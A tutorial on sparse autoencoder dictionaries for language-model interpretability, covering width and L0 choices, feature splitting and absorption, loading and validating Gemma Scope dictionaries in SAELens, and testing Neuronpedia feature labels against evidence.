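Memory sets the first limit on width. Activations in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream have 2,304 numbers. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, the encoder needs a weight for every pair of input number and feature, and the decoder needs as many again:

2 × 2,304 × 16,384 = 75,497,472 parameters

The biases and thresholds add only about 35,000. At 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per parameter, the dictionary takes up 0.3 GB. The largest dictionaries for the same model have 2²⁰ features, a little over a million:

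2 × 2,304 × 1,048,576 ≈ 4.83 billion parameters

This dictionary takes up about 19 GB and has nearly twice as many parameters as the 2.6-billion-parameter model it is meant to explain. Storing the parameters at 16 bits halves the size, and Lieberum and colleagues found that using 16 bits for both the model and the dictionary made a negligible difference to the results.

Larger models have longer activations, so a dictionary of the same width takes more memory. For Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen gives an activation size of 5,120 and a dictionary width of 81,920, so the dictionary for one layer takes 3.4 GB at 32 bits. Dictionaries for all 64 layers would take about 215 GB. This doesn't matter when studying one layer, but studying circuits requires holding dictionaries for many layers in memory at once. Google DeepMind therefore suggests 16k features for circuits, although wider dictionaries give more detail.

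A wider dictionary, if it fits in memory, reconstructs activations more accurately at the same L0, though the gains shrink as width increases. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The first doubling cut the mean squared error by 0.50, to 2.22, and the last cut it by 0.07, to 1.14.

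### Why no width is the right one

A wider dictionary can also divide one feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. A researcher who removed only one of the three could easily underestimate how much the model relies on recognising base64.

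Splitting would be harmless if it stopped at some width where every feature was as fine-grained as the model's own concepts. Leask and colleagues looked for signs of such a width. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of a dictionary's completeness adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had the information and now counts it twice. There are too many combinations to test, so the researchers used the similarity between feature directions as a shortcut for telling which features add new information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these was active on the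 phrase "make sure", where the smaller dictionary's error rose by twice as much as the larger one's.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features in large dictionaries are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of such components, it picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

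The cause is the preference for short descriptions, which also favoured R over P and Q in the earlier example with two-number activations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one feature to describe the same square. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it no longer shows that the model treats colour and shape separately.

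Leask and colleagues' result undermines the hope that researchers can find the true list of concepts just by making a dictionary large enough, but it does not rule out that canonical units exist. They studied two models and no very large dictionaries, and the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Its pieces also depend on the width they chose for it, so "famous people" is not necessarily more basic than "Einstein". They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task.

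Gemma Scope makes this easy at one middle layer of each of its two smaller models, layer 12 of 2B and layer 20 of 9B. There it has six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 features, with matching training settings. If a finding appears at only one of them, it may be a product of the width. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues generally recommend 64k or 256k. (The release post writes 262k for the second because the exact number is 262,144.)

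### Matryoshka training

Gemma Scope 2 is designed to reduce a related fault called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for animals and another for dogs. On the word "dog", it can use one fewer active feature by building the animal direction into the dog feature and leaving the animal feature off. The animal feature then covers every animal except dogs. It still looks sensible on most example passages, so a researcher is unlikely to notice that dogs are missing.

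Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, makes the first part of the dictionary work on its own. The features have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors from several reconstructions:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. In Chanin's dictionaries for Gemma 4 E4B, for example, m is 2,048, then 16,384, then the full 65,536. If the animal feature is among the first 2,048 and the dog feature is not, the first reconstruction of "dog" needs the animal feature, so there is no longer a benefit to leaving it off. The early features therefore tend to stay general, while later ones add detail.

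The method reduces absorption, but the choice of width still matters. McDougall and colleagues list whether it helps with feature splitting as an open problem. For people who prefer Gemma 2, *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* offers dictionaries of this kind for every layer of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, as well as Gemma 3 1B, trained with computing time left over from a MATS project.

### L0

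With a low L0, each token has a short list of active features that a person can read through, but the dictionary leaves out more of the activation. If L0 is too low, the dictionary can also merge concepts, as in the colour and shape example, where a limit of one active feature rules out describing blue and square separately. A high L0 gives a more accurate reconstruction and a longer list. In McDougall and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 1B, raising L0 improved reconstruction and had little effect on how well a language model could describe the features. For a beginner, the main drawback of a high L0 may be having more features to inspect.

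In the first suite, L0 was a by-product of the weight on the sparsity penalty, so Lieberum and colleagues trained several dictionaries with different weights and published the range. For the second, McDougall and colleagues set a target, T, and penalised departures from it:

penalty = λ · (2 / T) · (L0 − T)²

With a target of 50, the penalty is zero at an L0 of 50, 4λ at 60 and 100λ at 100. The old penalty would have been 50λ, 60λ and 100λ, so it always pushed towards fewer active features.

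They also added a penalty on features that are active too often. Gemma Scope had a cluster of features that were active on a very large share of tokens, and such features tend to be a little harder to describe. A strong version of the new penalty removed every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This may be a drawback if a model represents something that is true of a third of all tokens, such as being inside computer code, because a dictionary without frequent features has to split it into pieces or leave it in the reconstruction error.

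Gemma Scope 2 labels its L0 values "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "large" or "big". The top group starts at 60 on the download page and at 90 in the release post, but each dictionary's configuration file gives the exact value. McDougall and colleagues recommend medium for most tasks. Medium dictionaries are available only at the four selected layers of each model, since the sets that cover every layer have L0 targets of 10 and 100. A researcher whose patching results point to layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B has to use a target of 10 or 100 there, or move to layer 17 or 22.

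## Loading a dictionary in SAELens and checking that it works

Loading a released dictionary takes a few lines of Python. Most mistakes produce plausible numbers and no error message, so the checks afterwards matter more than the loading. Gemma Scope's 16,384-feature dictionary for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is good for practice because Neuronpedia has published measurements for comparison.

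### From installation to reconstruction

The command `pip install sae-lens` installs the library. SAELens' *Usage Guide* documents the calls for the remaining steps, which fit together like this:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

gpu = "cuda"
model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gemma-2-2b", device=gpu)
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
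                          "layer_12/width_16k/canonical", device=gpu)

tokens = model.to_tokens(text)             # text is any passage
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache["blocks.12.hook_resid_post"]     # the activations
f = sae.encode(x)                          # the feature activations
x_hat = sae.decode(f)                      # the reconstruction
```

`SAE.from_pretrained` needs the name of a release and the id of one dictionary in it. SAELens has a built-in list of releases and downloads the weights from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. It can also load any dictionary trained with SAELens and uploaded there, with the repository name as the release name and the path inside the repository as the id. For each token, `x` holds 2,304 numbers, `f` holds 16,384 (nearly all zero) and `x_hat` holds 2,304 again.

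The line that fetches `x` is the easiest to get wrong. A hook point is a named place in the model where a user can read or change the activation. `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after layer 12 adds its output, and `blocks.12.hook_resid_pre` is the same stream just before. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use the "pre" points, as Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* shows for the first layer. OpenAI's dictionaries for the same model use "post", according to Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai*. Bloom's layer 7 is therefore the same place as OpenAI's layer 6. The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so the code runs without an error even if the activation comes from the wrong layer. `sae.cfg.metadata` lists the right model and hook point, along with the context size, which is the length of the training passages in tokens.

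By default, TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyse. The predictions stay the same, but the intermediate activations change, and most dictionaries were trained on activations from the original weights. The code therefore loads the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`, which skips the rewriting.

The guide's first encoding example uses random numbers in place of activations. This is fine for checking that the shapes match, but the L0 and error it prints are meaningless.

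### What version 6 changed

A lot of example code for this step predates version 6 of SAELens, which came out on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens*. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return three things: the dictionary, its original configuration, and (where available) a list of how often each feature was active. Older SAELens documentation explains that the configuration was there to help with debugging. Code from that time therefore looks like this:

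`sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(...)`

Since version 6, the method has returned only the dictionary, as the equivalent methods in TransformerLens and Hugging Face's Transformers library do. According to the SAELens migration guide, the old three-value line should still work but gives a deprecation warning. On an older installation, the new one-value line stores all three values in `sae`, so the next call to `sae.encode` fails.

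A separate method returns the other two values. The migration guide calls it `load_from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity`, but the worked example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses `from_pretrained_with_cfg_and_sparsity`, so that is the version to try first.

McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 five months after SAELens version 6, but the example code on their page for Gemma 3 4B still unpacks three values. The code also uses the release name `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, while the SAELens usage guide uses `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. If a name fails, readers can look it up in SAELens's table of pretrained dictionaries.

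Most of the other changes in version 6 concern training. The developers gave each kind of sparse autoencoder its own class, removed options that had confused new users, and separated the training code from language models so that people could also use it on other models, such as vision models. They expected most users to load dictionaries rather than train them, so they put the loading change first in the migration guide.

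### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Decoding an activation does not affect the model, so researchers test whether the model can work with the reconstruction by splicing it in. They replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ during a run, and every later layer then computes from x̂.

`HookedSAETransformer`, SAELens's extension of the TransformerLens model class, runs the model with the dictionary attached in one call, `model.run_with_saes(tokens, saes=[sae])`, and removes the dictionary afterwards. `run_with_cache_with_saes` also stores the feature activations, and `run_with_hooks_with_saes` lets the user change them during the run, for instance by setting one feature to zero. `add_sae`, by contrast, leaves the dictionary attached until the user calls `reset_saes`. People who work in notebooks easily forget to call `reset_saes` and then take all their later measurements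 with the dictionary still attached.

Setting a feature to zero in a spliced model changes the output for two reasons. The feature is gone, and the reconstruction was never quite equal to the activation in the first place. SAELens has an option, `use_error_term`, that removes the second effect. It computes the reconstruction error, x − x̂, before the intervention and adds it back afterwards. If the user changes feature i from fᵢ to fᵢ′, and dᵢ is the feature's direction, the later layers receive

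x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) dᵢ

This is the original activation with only that feature's contribution changed. If the user changes nothing, the model behaves exactly as it did without the dictionary.

The error can still contain part of what the researcher meant to remove. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the L1 penalty shrank feature R, so the dictionary rebuilt (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6) and left an error of (0.3, 0.4). Setting R to zero gives (0, 0) without the error term and (0.3, 0.4) with it, which points along R, so a tenth of the concept remains. If setting a feature to zero has little effect when the error is included, the feature may matter little, or the model may be using the part the dictionary missed. SAELens also lets users set the error to zero, and comparing the two runs helps to tell these explanations apart.

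### Using the dictionary without TransformerLens

A SAELens dictionary is an ordinary PyTorch module, so it works on activations from any source as long as they have the right length. With Hugging Face Transformers, the user attaches a small function to `model.layers[12]`, which saves the layer's output during a run, and then passes the saved output to `sae.encode`. The output of a Hugging Face layer corresponds to a "post" hook point, and the names differ: `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in GPT-2 becomes `transformer.h.1`. Some dictionaries list the Hugging Face name in their metadata. (Hugging Face can also return the activations of all layers as one list, but that list starts with the embeddings, so the output of layer 12 is at index 13.)

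The nnsight library does the same job with less code. Inside a block that begins `with model.trace(prompt):`, the user can read or overwrite `model.model.layers[12].output[0]` directly. Chanin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia runs gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 70B through nnsight, so beginners who use the library can expect it to be well tested. However, the nnsight intervention in the usage guide writes the decoded features back without the error term, so its result is best compared with a run that contains the unaltered reconstruction, not with the original model.

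`HookedSAETransformer` does not support Gemma 3. For Gemma 3 models, SAELens has `SAETransformerBridge`, which offers the same methods but is still in beta. The developers recommend the older class for GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

### Three checks and what they miss

These lines compute two of the three usual checks:

```python
x, f, x_hat = x[0, 1:], f[0, 1:], x_hat[0, 1:]   # drop the start-of-text token
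l0 = (f > 0).sum(-1).float().mean()
explained = 1 - (x - x_hat).pow(2).sum() / (x - x.mean(0)).pow(2).sum()
```

One short passage gives only a rough idea. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each.

Neuronpedia lists an L0 (active features per token) of 80.47 for the practice dictionary, so a result of 5 or 900 on ordinary English text would mean that something is wrong. A result near 80 is weaker evidence that the dictionary is working, because it does not show that the right features are active or that they add up to something close to the original activation.

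Neuronpedia reports a variance explained of 0.75, so the reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance. This measure weights every part of the activation equally, but the model's output may depend heavily on a small part of it and very little on a large part.

The rise in prediction loss shows whether the lost part affects the model's predictions. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the practice dictionary spliced in, the loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05. A rise of 0.11 means the model gives the right token about 10% less probability, since e^−0.11 ≈ 0.90.

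Neuronpedia also expresses this as a score, using the loss of 12.44 when the activation is removed altogether:

(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99

The score makes the dictionary look better than it is because the baseline is so easy to beat. The baseline loss of 12.44 is about what a model would get by guessing at random from Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, since log(256,000) ≈ 12.45. A stricter test is to compare the loss with that of a weaker language model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, mention that GPT-4 with a dictionary spliced in predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute. They reduce such drops in performance by slightly adjusting the language model to fit a finished dictionary, but the researcher is then studying a slightly different model.

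Researchers already disagreed about how much the rise in loss matters when Bloom released the GPT-2 dictionaries. One critic argued that a dictionary has to preserve the model's performance on all kinds of text before anyone should trust its features, because almost any description fits a narrow enough set of prompts and may fail on the next one. Others replied that a dictionary doesn't need a competitive loss to explain one narrow task or to monitor a model. They also disagreed about what language models are like inside. If a model runs on a few general algorithms, a dictionary that works only on some text has probably missed them, but if it is a huge collection of separate rules of thumb, a good local description may be all there is to find.

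Both sides have reason to test a dictionary on the task they care about, because average loss can hide a failure there. In the same discussion, one participant looked at an attention head that attended to "Mary" and not "John", and rebuilt the residual stream before it from only the strongest features. Three features were enough to keep the head attending to "Mary", but more were needed when "Martha" replaced "John". A reconstruction can therefore be accurate enough to distinguish two very different names but not two similar ones, with hardly any effect on the average loss.

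Published losses are also usually measured with only one dictionary spliced into the model. Researchers who splice in several at once, as some circuit projects require, should measure the combined loss, because the errors may add up.

### A failure at 128 tokens

Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries seemed to pass all three checks. GPT-2 small had a loss of about 3.3 unmodified, and with any one of the 12 dictionaries spliced in, Bloom reported a loss between 3.32 and 3.57. Another researcher then tested two of them, for layers 1 and 7, with separately written evaluation code:

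| | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Bloom | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| Loss, second researcher's first test | 5.95 | 4.29 |
| Loss, second researcher on Bloom's dataset | 6.45 | 4.38 |
| Variance explained, Bloom | 98% | 93% |
| Variance explained, second researcher on Bloom's dataset | 95% | 86% |
| L0, Bloom | 14.7 | 57.3 |
| L0, second researcher on Bloom's dataset | 15 | 59.2 |

The second researcher thought the mistake was equally likely to be in their own code or in Bloom's, and first considered padding, the blank tokens that fill out short passages in a batch. These are easy to predict, so counting them would have made Bloom's loss look too low, but Bloom had used hardly any. He wondered whether his figures came from too small a sample at the end of training, but a larger sample gave similar ones. He had also let the model write text with a dictionary inserted, and the text seemed about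 as good as without it.

Bloom then put the chance of a simple bug at 80%, most likely the wrong hook point. His dictionaries take the residual stream before each layer, so anyone who used the stream after it would be one layer off. But the second researcher had already compared the activations from nnsight with those from TransformerLens and found them identical. Bloom next suspected the dataset. He had trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so the second researcher repeated the test on that, and the loss got slightly worse.

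Bloom then loaded one of the second researcher's own dictionaries, and it did very badly. Both researchers' code subtracts a constant from each activation before encoding, but Bloom thought that only his did. Undoing the subtraction helped with that dictionary, so for a while he thought he had the answer. When he tried the same correction on the rest of the dictionaries, it helped with only some of them.

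Logan Riggs got results close to Bloom's and then found that the real difference was passage length. Bloom had trained and tested on passages of 128 tokens, while the second researcher had tested on much longer ones. When the second researcher cut the test passages to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's. Both researchers' original measurements had been correct for the passage lengths they tested.

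Of the three checks, the loss showed the problem most clearly. L0 barely changed. At layer 1 the dictionary still explained 95% of the variance on long passages, which most people would accept, but the loss nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.45. At that loss, the model gave the right token about a twenty-third of its usual probability.

Nobody established exactly why length mattered so much. The second researcher's dictionaries for another small model, Pythia-70M, were also trained on at most 128 tokens at a time, yet they did not get worse on longer text. The reason may be that Pythia tracks position differently. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so at token 500 the input to Bloom's dictionaries included a vector that had never occurred in training. This explanation would also fit the greater damage at layer 1, close to where GPT-2 adds the vector.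 But the Pythia dictionaries were also trained on passages of varying length, which may have helped.

Longer training passages reduce the risk. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 for the practice dictionary, against 128 for Bloom's and 64 for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Very short prompts, such as five words, make a dictionary look better than it will on a page of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error starts close to zero and climbs rapidly over the first few tokens. A plot of error against token position shows both effects, which an average over all positions can hide.

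### When the numbers look wrong

Special tokens and normalisation cause problems even on passages of the right length. Lieberum and colleagues left the tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of training, but `run_with_saes` replaces the activation at every token, including the first. If the loss is far above the published figure, restoring the first token's original activation may help. This can be done by switching on the error term and setting the error to zero at every other token. In chat prompts, the markers that open the user's turn have much larger activations than ordinary words, and Lieberum and colleagues left these markers out when they trained their chat dictionaries.

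Normalisation means rescaling activations before encoding them. Lieberum and colleagues did this during training and then built the scaling into the finished weights, so users of Gemma Scope should not rescale anything. OpenAI trained its GPT-2 dictionaries on activations with the mean subtracted and the length set to one, so users of those dictionaries need to normalise activations the same way. The small dictionary from earlier fails when the input has the wrong scale. With a threshold of 4.5 on every feature, it rebuilds (3, 4) perfectly from R alone. No features activate if the input is scaled down to (0.3, 0.4), while scaling it up to (30, 40) activates all three and gives (60, 80), twice the input.

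| Cause | Typical symptom | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hook point | Low or negative variance explained on all text, with no error message | Compare the layer and "pre" or "post" with the metadata; load the model without processing |
| Special tokens | A huge error at one or two tokens, often the first | Leave these tokens out of the averages and keep their original activations |
| Normalisation | Almost no active features, or far too many, on every token | Find out what scaling the dictionary expects; use `encode` instead of multiplying by the weights by hand |
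| Context length | Good results on short passages, and a loss that climbs at later tokens | Plot the error by position; stay within the context size |
| Base dictionary on a chat model | Good results on the base model and poor ones on the chat model | Run the same text through both; use a chat dictionary if one exists |

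## Reading a feature page on Neuronpedia and testing its label

A dictionary that passes these checks is still only a long list of numbered features. To find out what a feature responds to, most newcomers look it up on Neuronpedia, which gives each feature a page of evidence. The page usually also has a label written by a language model that saw part of that evidence. The label is the quickest part to read, but it can be badly wrong, so it is best treated as a guess to test against the rest of the page.

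### The parts of a feature page

According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a feature's full name consists of the model, the dictionary and an index. For example, `gemma-2-2b@3-gemmascope-res-16k:6510` is feature 6510 in the 16,384-feature dictionary for the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 at layer 16 is unrelated to it. People without an index can search more than 50 million features on Neuronpedia by the meaning of their labels or by text.

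The strongest activating texts are passages in which the feature reaches its highest values, with the active tokens highlighted. Neuronpedia takes them from a fixed sample, which for feature 6510 is 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. If the feature also activates on a kind of text that is not in the sample, the page cannot show it.

The page lists the tokens that the feature promotes most, under "positive logits", and those it suppresses most, under "negative logits". Each token's score is essentially the dot product of the feature's direction and the vector that the model uses to compute that token's logit, so it comes from the weights, without running any text. This calculation skips every layer between the feature and the output, so for an early layer the lists are only a hint about the feature's effect on the output.

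A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. For feature 6510 it is 1.711%, or about 81,000 tokens in the sample, far more than anyone will read. A feature for the word "dashboard" in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B has a density of 0.003% on Neuronpedia, or about 90 tokens in its sample, few enough for one person to look at them all.

| Automatic label | Promoted tokens | Suppressed tokens | Density |
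|---|---|---|---|
| references to specific theories or methods in a scientific context (feature 6510) | SPS, SRA, SBA, Snyder | LUMP, InjectMocks, Irons | 1.711% |
| dashboard | Dashboard, dashboards, DASH | wine, Bitter, bite | 0.003% |
| documentation links and related topics | Introduction, Concepts, Installation | official, documentation, documents | 0.006% |

Neuronpedia users can vote on labels and add their own. Some labels have a score out of 100, but many have none. For example, one layer-24 feature of Gemma 2 2B has three labels, all without scores.

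The last two parts are for experiments. In the test box, users enter any text and see how active the feature is on each token. They can use the steering tool to see how the feature affects the model's output.

### Testing the label of feature 6510

Neuronpedia's label for feature 6510 concerns scientific theories and methods, but the feature's ten most promoted tokens all begin with S. One of them is the surname Snyder, which has no obvious connection to scientific theories.

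Promoted tokens are normally weak evidence at layer 3, but they are stronger evidence in Gemma 2 because the model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute logits. A direction that points towards S-words at the output therefore also points towards them at the input. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label without seeing the promoted tokens, because it used an OpenAI method that relies only on tokens and activations. Neuronpedia added promoted tokens to its own version of that method in May 2025.

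Two sentences entered in the test box can distinguish between the two explanations. "Quantum field theory predicts the magnetic moment of the electron" is about a scientific theory and has no word that begins with S. "Seven sisters sold silver spoons" isn't about a scientific theory, and every word begins with S. If the feature is active throughout the second sentence and inactive on the first, the label is wrong.

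Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, ran a much larger test that included this very feature. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded which features were active on the word in question. As a detector of words that begin with S, feature 6510 had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision P (the share of the detected words that do begin with S) and recall R (the share of S-words that the feature detects):

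F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1, so the feature does track the first letter but makes mistakes. The density already hinted at this, since words that begin with S probably make up more than 1.7% of English text. A short loop finds the words it misses, using the model from the earlier code:

```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res",
                          "layer_3/width_16k/average_l0_59", device=gpu)

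for word in [" snake", " silver", " short", " table"]:
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(model.to_tokens("The word is" + word))
    f = sae.encode(cache["blocks.3.hook_resid_post"])[0, -1]
    print(word, f[6510].item(), f[1085].item())
```

The loop reads only the last token, so it works for single-token words. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to forms of "short", was active instead, so it is included here.

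They then checked whether feature 1085 also carries the information that "short" begins with S. Its direction overlaps with the "begins with S" direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does, but it is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Setting it to zero harmed the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. The harm could have come from losing information about which word the model was reading, so they left the part of feature 1085 that points along the S direction in place and set only the rest to zero. This had no significant effect, so the harm had come from removing the S part.

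This is feature absorption, as in the earlier example of a dog feature that takes over the animal direction. A newcomer could now replace the automatic label with the tested claim that feature 6510 detects most words beginning with S, but that feature 1085 carries that information on "short".

### How language models write and score labels

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open labelling pipeline from the research group EleutherAI. The pipeline first runs a dictionary over 10 million tokens and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then shows Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and the model writes a short description. Finally, a language model tries to predict from the description where the feature is active.

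In detection scoring, the scoring model is given the label and a shuffled set of passages, and must pick out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model must judge whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token, which costs at least five times as much.

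For most of their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored the labels of more than 500 features, using 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. They drew the activating passages evenly from ten levels of activation strength, so a label that fitted only the strongest cases would lose points. With a 131,072-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. The labels are clearly informative, but a quarter of them scored below 0.63 on detection.

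People rated how well each of 81 labels fit its passages, and their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly better than those from Llama, and both scored similarly to labels that a person wrote.

Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with it. One feature is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label was specific enough for recognising the right word when it was marked, but too vague for finding the right passages.

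McDougall and colleagues used a form of detection for Gemma Scope 2. They gave a labelling model passages where a feature was active and passages where it was not, had it write a description, and then had it sort a new, shuffled list of passages into the same two groups. In this test, at four layers of Gemma 3 1B, they found frequent features a little harder to describe than rare ones.

Part of that difference may come from the test itself. Almost any passage of 32 tokens contains a word that begins with S, so a scoring model with the correct label for feature 6510 would choose nearly every passage and score close to chance. Fuzzing suits such a feature better because it tests particular tokens. More generally, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that these scores make it hard to separate the quality of the label from the quality of the feature.

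Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200, while detection scoring costs $588 for every 100,000. Scoring is about thirty times as expensive per feature, which probably explains why so many labels on Neuronpedia have no score.

When labels have no scores, disagreement between them is a useful warning. On Neuronpedia, the layer-16 feature that happens to share the index 6510 has labels from three models: "phrases indicating inability or restrictions", "Punctuation, especially quotes and commas" and "timestamp seconds". A label can also fail to be a description at all. One recent label for a Gemma 3 27B feature is just the labelling model's unfinished working. It came from one of Neuronpedia's newer methods, which shows the labelling model the 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the feature most promotes.

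### Why a plausible label can still mislead

A labelling model given only the strongest examples may miss text that activates the feature more weakly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. A label based on those passages scored 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and a label that covered these scored 0.93.

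Sampling more widely does not always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the labelling model wrote a worse label from the wider sample, and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54. A newcomer can run the dictionary over a few hundred passages, sort the tokens where the feature is active by activation strength, and read ten from the top, ten from the middle and ten from the bottom. It helps to write down a description before looking at the automatic one.

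Even if a label fits every passage that activates a feature, the feature may not activate on similar passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They did this for 2,061 features from the million-feature dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

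To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The raters found 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for further real examples. So the failures were mostly due to the features, not the imitations. The 82 failures are about 6% of the well-labelled features, but the true share may be higher, because the researchers left out rare features and those that stopped responding once the passages were shortened.

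They also found that wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity on average, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that wider dictionaries had higher label scores. Both can be true, because detection usually picks inactive passages at random. Those passages seldom contain cases a narrow feature should cover but misses, so the misses hardly affect the score.

Readers can easily repeat the sensitivity test with any chatbot and the test box. The prompt should include the active passages but not the label, since adding labels lowered the success rate in Tian and colleagues' early trials, apparently because some labels were too general. Entering a few shortened originals first shows whether the feature needs a longer passage.

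Absorption is one reason for misses such as "short". Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also used SAELens to reproduce it in a toy model with four made-up concepts. The dictionary learned all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, more general one, the feature for the general concept did not fire whenever the specific one was present.

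Their measure counts a miss as absorption only if one other feature affects the answer much more than the rest and overlaps with the missing direction. They think it underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the general feature still fires but more weakly than usual. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention heads have moved the first-letter information to the final token.

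To look for absorption, a newcomer can list the features that are active on a word the general feature misses and compare their directions with the general feature's. Setting the most likely absorbing feature to zero, with the error term on, then shows whether the model's answer depends on it. Chanin and colleagues also removed only the direction shared with the general feature, which rules out the possibility that the answer changed just because the model lost information about which word it was.

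Some misses occur because a feature responds to only one letter case. At layer 0, the same model has one feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". Neither fully matches the label "words that begin with L", but together they do, so it is worth testing both cases before suspecting absorption.

A label based on the texts that activate a feature also may not describe how the feature affects the model's output. The documentation feature in the table activates on links to documentation, but Neuronpedia lists "documentation" among the tokens it suppresses and "Introduction" and "Installation" among those it promotes. This would make sense if the feature helps the model predict what comes after such a link. Someone who used the feature to steer a model toward writing about documentation might get a list of section headings instead.

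The reverse also happens. Paulo and colleagues found a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, though the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. Its ordinary label scored only 0.6 on detection. For such features they introduced intervention scoring, which measures how much more likely a scoring model finds the label after reading text written with steering than after reading ordinary text:

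score = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)]

On average, features that scored worse on fuzzing scored slightly better on this measure. A poor fuzzing score may therefore mean that the feature is easier to explain by its effect.

To try this by hand, a newcomer can steer with the feature on about ten neutral prompts and compare the output with unsteered text. Very strong steering can make almost any feature seem to have an obvious effect, because the model starts repeating the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, measured by how much the steering changes the model's predictions. A newcomer can make a simple version of this comparison by also steering with a randomly chosen feature at a similar strength.

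### Good scores on models that have learned nothing

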